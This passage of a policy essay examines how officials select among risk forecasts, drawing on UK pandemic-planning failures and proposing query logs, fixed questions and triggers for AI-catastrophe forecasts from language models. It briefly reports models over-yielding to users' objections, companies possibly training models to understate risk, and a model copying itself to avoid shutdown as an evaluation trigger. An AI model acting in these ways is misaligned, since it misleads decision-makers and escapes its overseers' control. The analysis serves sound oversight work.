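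People seem to treat advice less fairly when they want a particular answer. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) summarises research in which people gave favourable evidence more weight than equally informative unfavourable evidence, and trusted sources less when those sources disagreed with them. People usually look for a plausible justification for believing what they like, and forecasts of AI catastrophe offer plenty. A minister who dislikes a figure of 12.3% can reasonably object that the models may be repeating their training data, but is biased if they would not raise the same objection to 0.47%. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment on this kind of choice between rival explanations of the same information, and notes that switching explanations can change a person's beliefs a great deal.

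Advice can also make people more confident without making them think more. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), a quarter of the plans people submitted after seeing an AI's advice were more than 80% similar to that advice, compared with 1% of plans from people who saw none. People who saw the advice also gained more confidence in themselves during the task.

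AI models may also lower or raise their forecasts too much when users object. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that when language models couldn't see their first answer, they reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as an ideal reasoner would, but to supporting advice about as strongly as they should. If a user's objection justified lowering a forecast from 10% to 8%, a model that reacted 2.58 times as strongly would lower it to about 5%. The experiment didn't involve catastrophe forecasts, but it suggests that an official might be able to argue a model down to a preferred number and then present it as the model's own forecast.

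### British pandemic planning before 2020

The British government had years of expert warnings about pandemics before Covid-19 and acted on only some of them. Hallett (2024), chair of the country's Covid-19 inquiry, traced in *Module 1 report* what officials assessed, rehearsed, recommended and left undone.

Official UK risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of Covid-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance each year, since there had been three in the twentieth century. At that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is 26%. Officials also told him that a "reasonable worst case" would kill 750,000 people. They had given him the probability of any flu pandemic but the death toll of a very bad one, so he still didn't know how likely a pandemic that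 deadly was.

Planners treated other new diseases as a much smaller threat than flu. In the 2019 assessment, the worst case was 820,000 deaths for flu but 200 for any other emerging disease. The 200 figure came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. The expert committee that produced it had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond an event of that kind, but the health department used the number without allowing for the warning. Hallett calls the lack of a scenario for a coronavirus pandemic a fundamental error, because SARS and the related disease MERS had made such a pandemic foreseeable.

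The government rehearsed both kinds of outbreak in 2016. Exercise Alice simulated 50 cases of MERS in England and produced 12 actions, which the health department never assigned to anyone. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic with more than 950 participants, found that British plans were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". When ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017, nobody mentioned that conclusion. They set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out further work.

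| Recommended or planned | Position in January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Briefing paper on how South Korea handled MERS (Alice) | Not completed |
| Comparison of quarantine and self-isolation (Alice) | Not completed |
| Considering whether non-essential workers should stay at home (ministers, 2017) | Left out of the board's work plan |
| Draft emergency legislation (board) | Completed |
| Managing large numbers of deaths (board) | Partly completed |
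| Extra capacity in health and social care (board) | Incomplete |
| Review of the 2011 flu strategy | Incomplete |

The government finished the draft legislation, which needed a few lawyers, but not the plans for extra capacity, which would have needed beds and staff. Nobody seems to have chosen this outcome openly. The health department was short-staffed and had assigned many of its people to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board didn't meet for a year from November 2018. Yet Hancock told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand". Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness, blamed the lack of action on "selective official memory capture".

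Officials lacked a wider set of scenarios and someone responsible for each action. A better probability would hardly have helped, since nothing in the table would obviously have changed if they had told Hancock 4% instead of 3%.

Inquiries follow disasters, so they examine warnings that came true, not neglected warnings about disasters that never happened. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, said that it lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Hallett's evidence is therefore more useful for showing how governments select from advice than for showing how often doing so is a mistake.

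### When a heeded warning looks like a false alarm

Acting on an earlier pandemic warning may have made British officials less careful. Britain had stockpiled vaccines and protective equipment before the swine flu pandemic of 2009–2010, but the illness was mild for most people and many of the stockpiles went unused. An official review the following year warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Hallett concludes that the episode still gave the government a false sense of security.

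The 2009 swine flu virus was mild, so precautions don't explain the low toll. In other cases it is much harder to tell whether precautions made the difference. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, Britain screened travellers and traced the contacts of people who fell ill. It had three cases, none of which spread. This could be because the precautions stopped a serious danger or because the danger was small to begin with.

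Suppose one forecaster says that a catastrophe has a 10% chance this decade, or 2% if the government takes precautions. Another says the risk is 1% either way. The government takes the precautions and nothing happens. The first forecaster gave this outcome a 98% chance and the second gave it 99%, so it barely helps us judge which of them was right. But the public sees that the government spent money on a disaster that didn't happen. If that leads the government to drop the precautions, and the first forecaster was right, the risk returns to 10%.

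Forecasters can state both probabilities in advance, 10% if the government doesn't act and 2% if it does, so that nobody later scores the 10% against a decade in which the government acted. If the government acts, only the 2% forecast can be scored, and the effect of the precautions remains untested. With epidemics, researchers can sometimes compare countries that acted with countries that didn't. South Korea, for example, expanded its testing and isolation capacity after MERS and responded quickly to Covid-19. No such comparison is possible for a catastrophe that affects the whole world.

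### What rules could prevent

Fixing the questions before anyone sees the answers would stop officials from picking the deadline or threshold that gives the forecast they want. AIRO already asks its models the same questions each week, and a government could promise to publish all the answers whenever it quotes one. But whoever writes the questions has a lot of power over the answers. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that "a forecast is only as good as the question behind it". British planners had something close to a fixed set of questions, using the same two disease scenarios in one assessment after another, and the set left out the pandemic that came. A good set therefore needs regular additions, with the old questions kept so that people can compare the answers over time.

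If a department logged every query, anyone could see when an official had asked repeatedly and chosen among the answers. For example, an official might quote a forecast of 4% when the log contains nine other answers averaging 10%. The log would also show when nobody had asked at all. But officials could ask on their own phones before making the logged query, and the department's log would not include those earlier answers.

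Logs are useful only if people outside the department can read them. England's local councils learned about Exercise Alice only in 2022, and saw the Cygnus report only after another body took legal action. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, the inquiry wants governments to publish their findings within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. It also wants one online archive open to everyone involved in emergency planning. In its June 2025 progress updates, the UK Government (2025) marked the recommendation on publishing preparedness reports as closed, but not the one on holding regular pandemic exercises.

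Triggers agreed in advance make it harder to explain away an unwelcome number, but they make small differences near the trigger very important. If AIRO's long-run level were 4.5% and chance typically moved its weekly median by one percentage point, nearly a third of the weekly figures would exceed a 5% trigger. An eight-week average would do so about 8% of the time if the weekly errors were independent. But averaging would delay the response to a real change, and it wouldn't help if a new model joined the panel and moved the median. It may be better to tie the most expensive measures to something evaluators can observe, such as a model that can copy itself and avoid being switched off, and use forecasts to trigger cheaper ones. Either kind of trigger also needs money and a named person responsible for it, or it could end up like the actions from Exercise Alice.

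Independence from AI companies is the hardest of these remedies to achieve. A research institute runs AIRO, but the models on its launch panel all came from two companies whose products a trigger might restrict. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged the public to be most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments to be most responsible for reducing them. So the organisations that would have to act on a high forecast would suffer less than the public if it were right. A company could also train its models to give lower estimates, either deliberately or as a side effect of discouraging answers that alarm customers. Auditors could repeat the questions on models with published weights, which developers can't change once people have downloaded them. Comparing the answers would reveal a sudden drop in one company's forecasts, but not an error that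 all the models share.

Governments can also ignore independent advice. Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that the national risk assessment did too little to guide decisions about preventing disasters. He made the same point to officials twice in 2014, and later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". The inquiry recommends an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness, and its chair, Heather Hallett, wants outside experts to challenge the planning of exercises. Ministers would find such advice more embarrassing to ignore if they had to answer it in public, with reasons and a date for each action, but they could still accept a recommendation and then fail to fund it.
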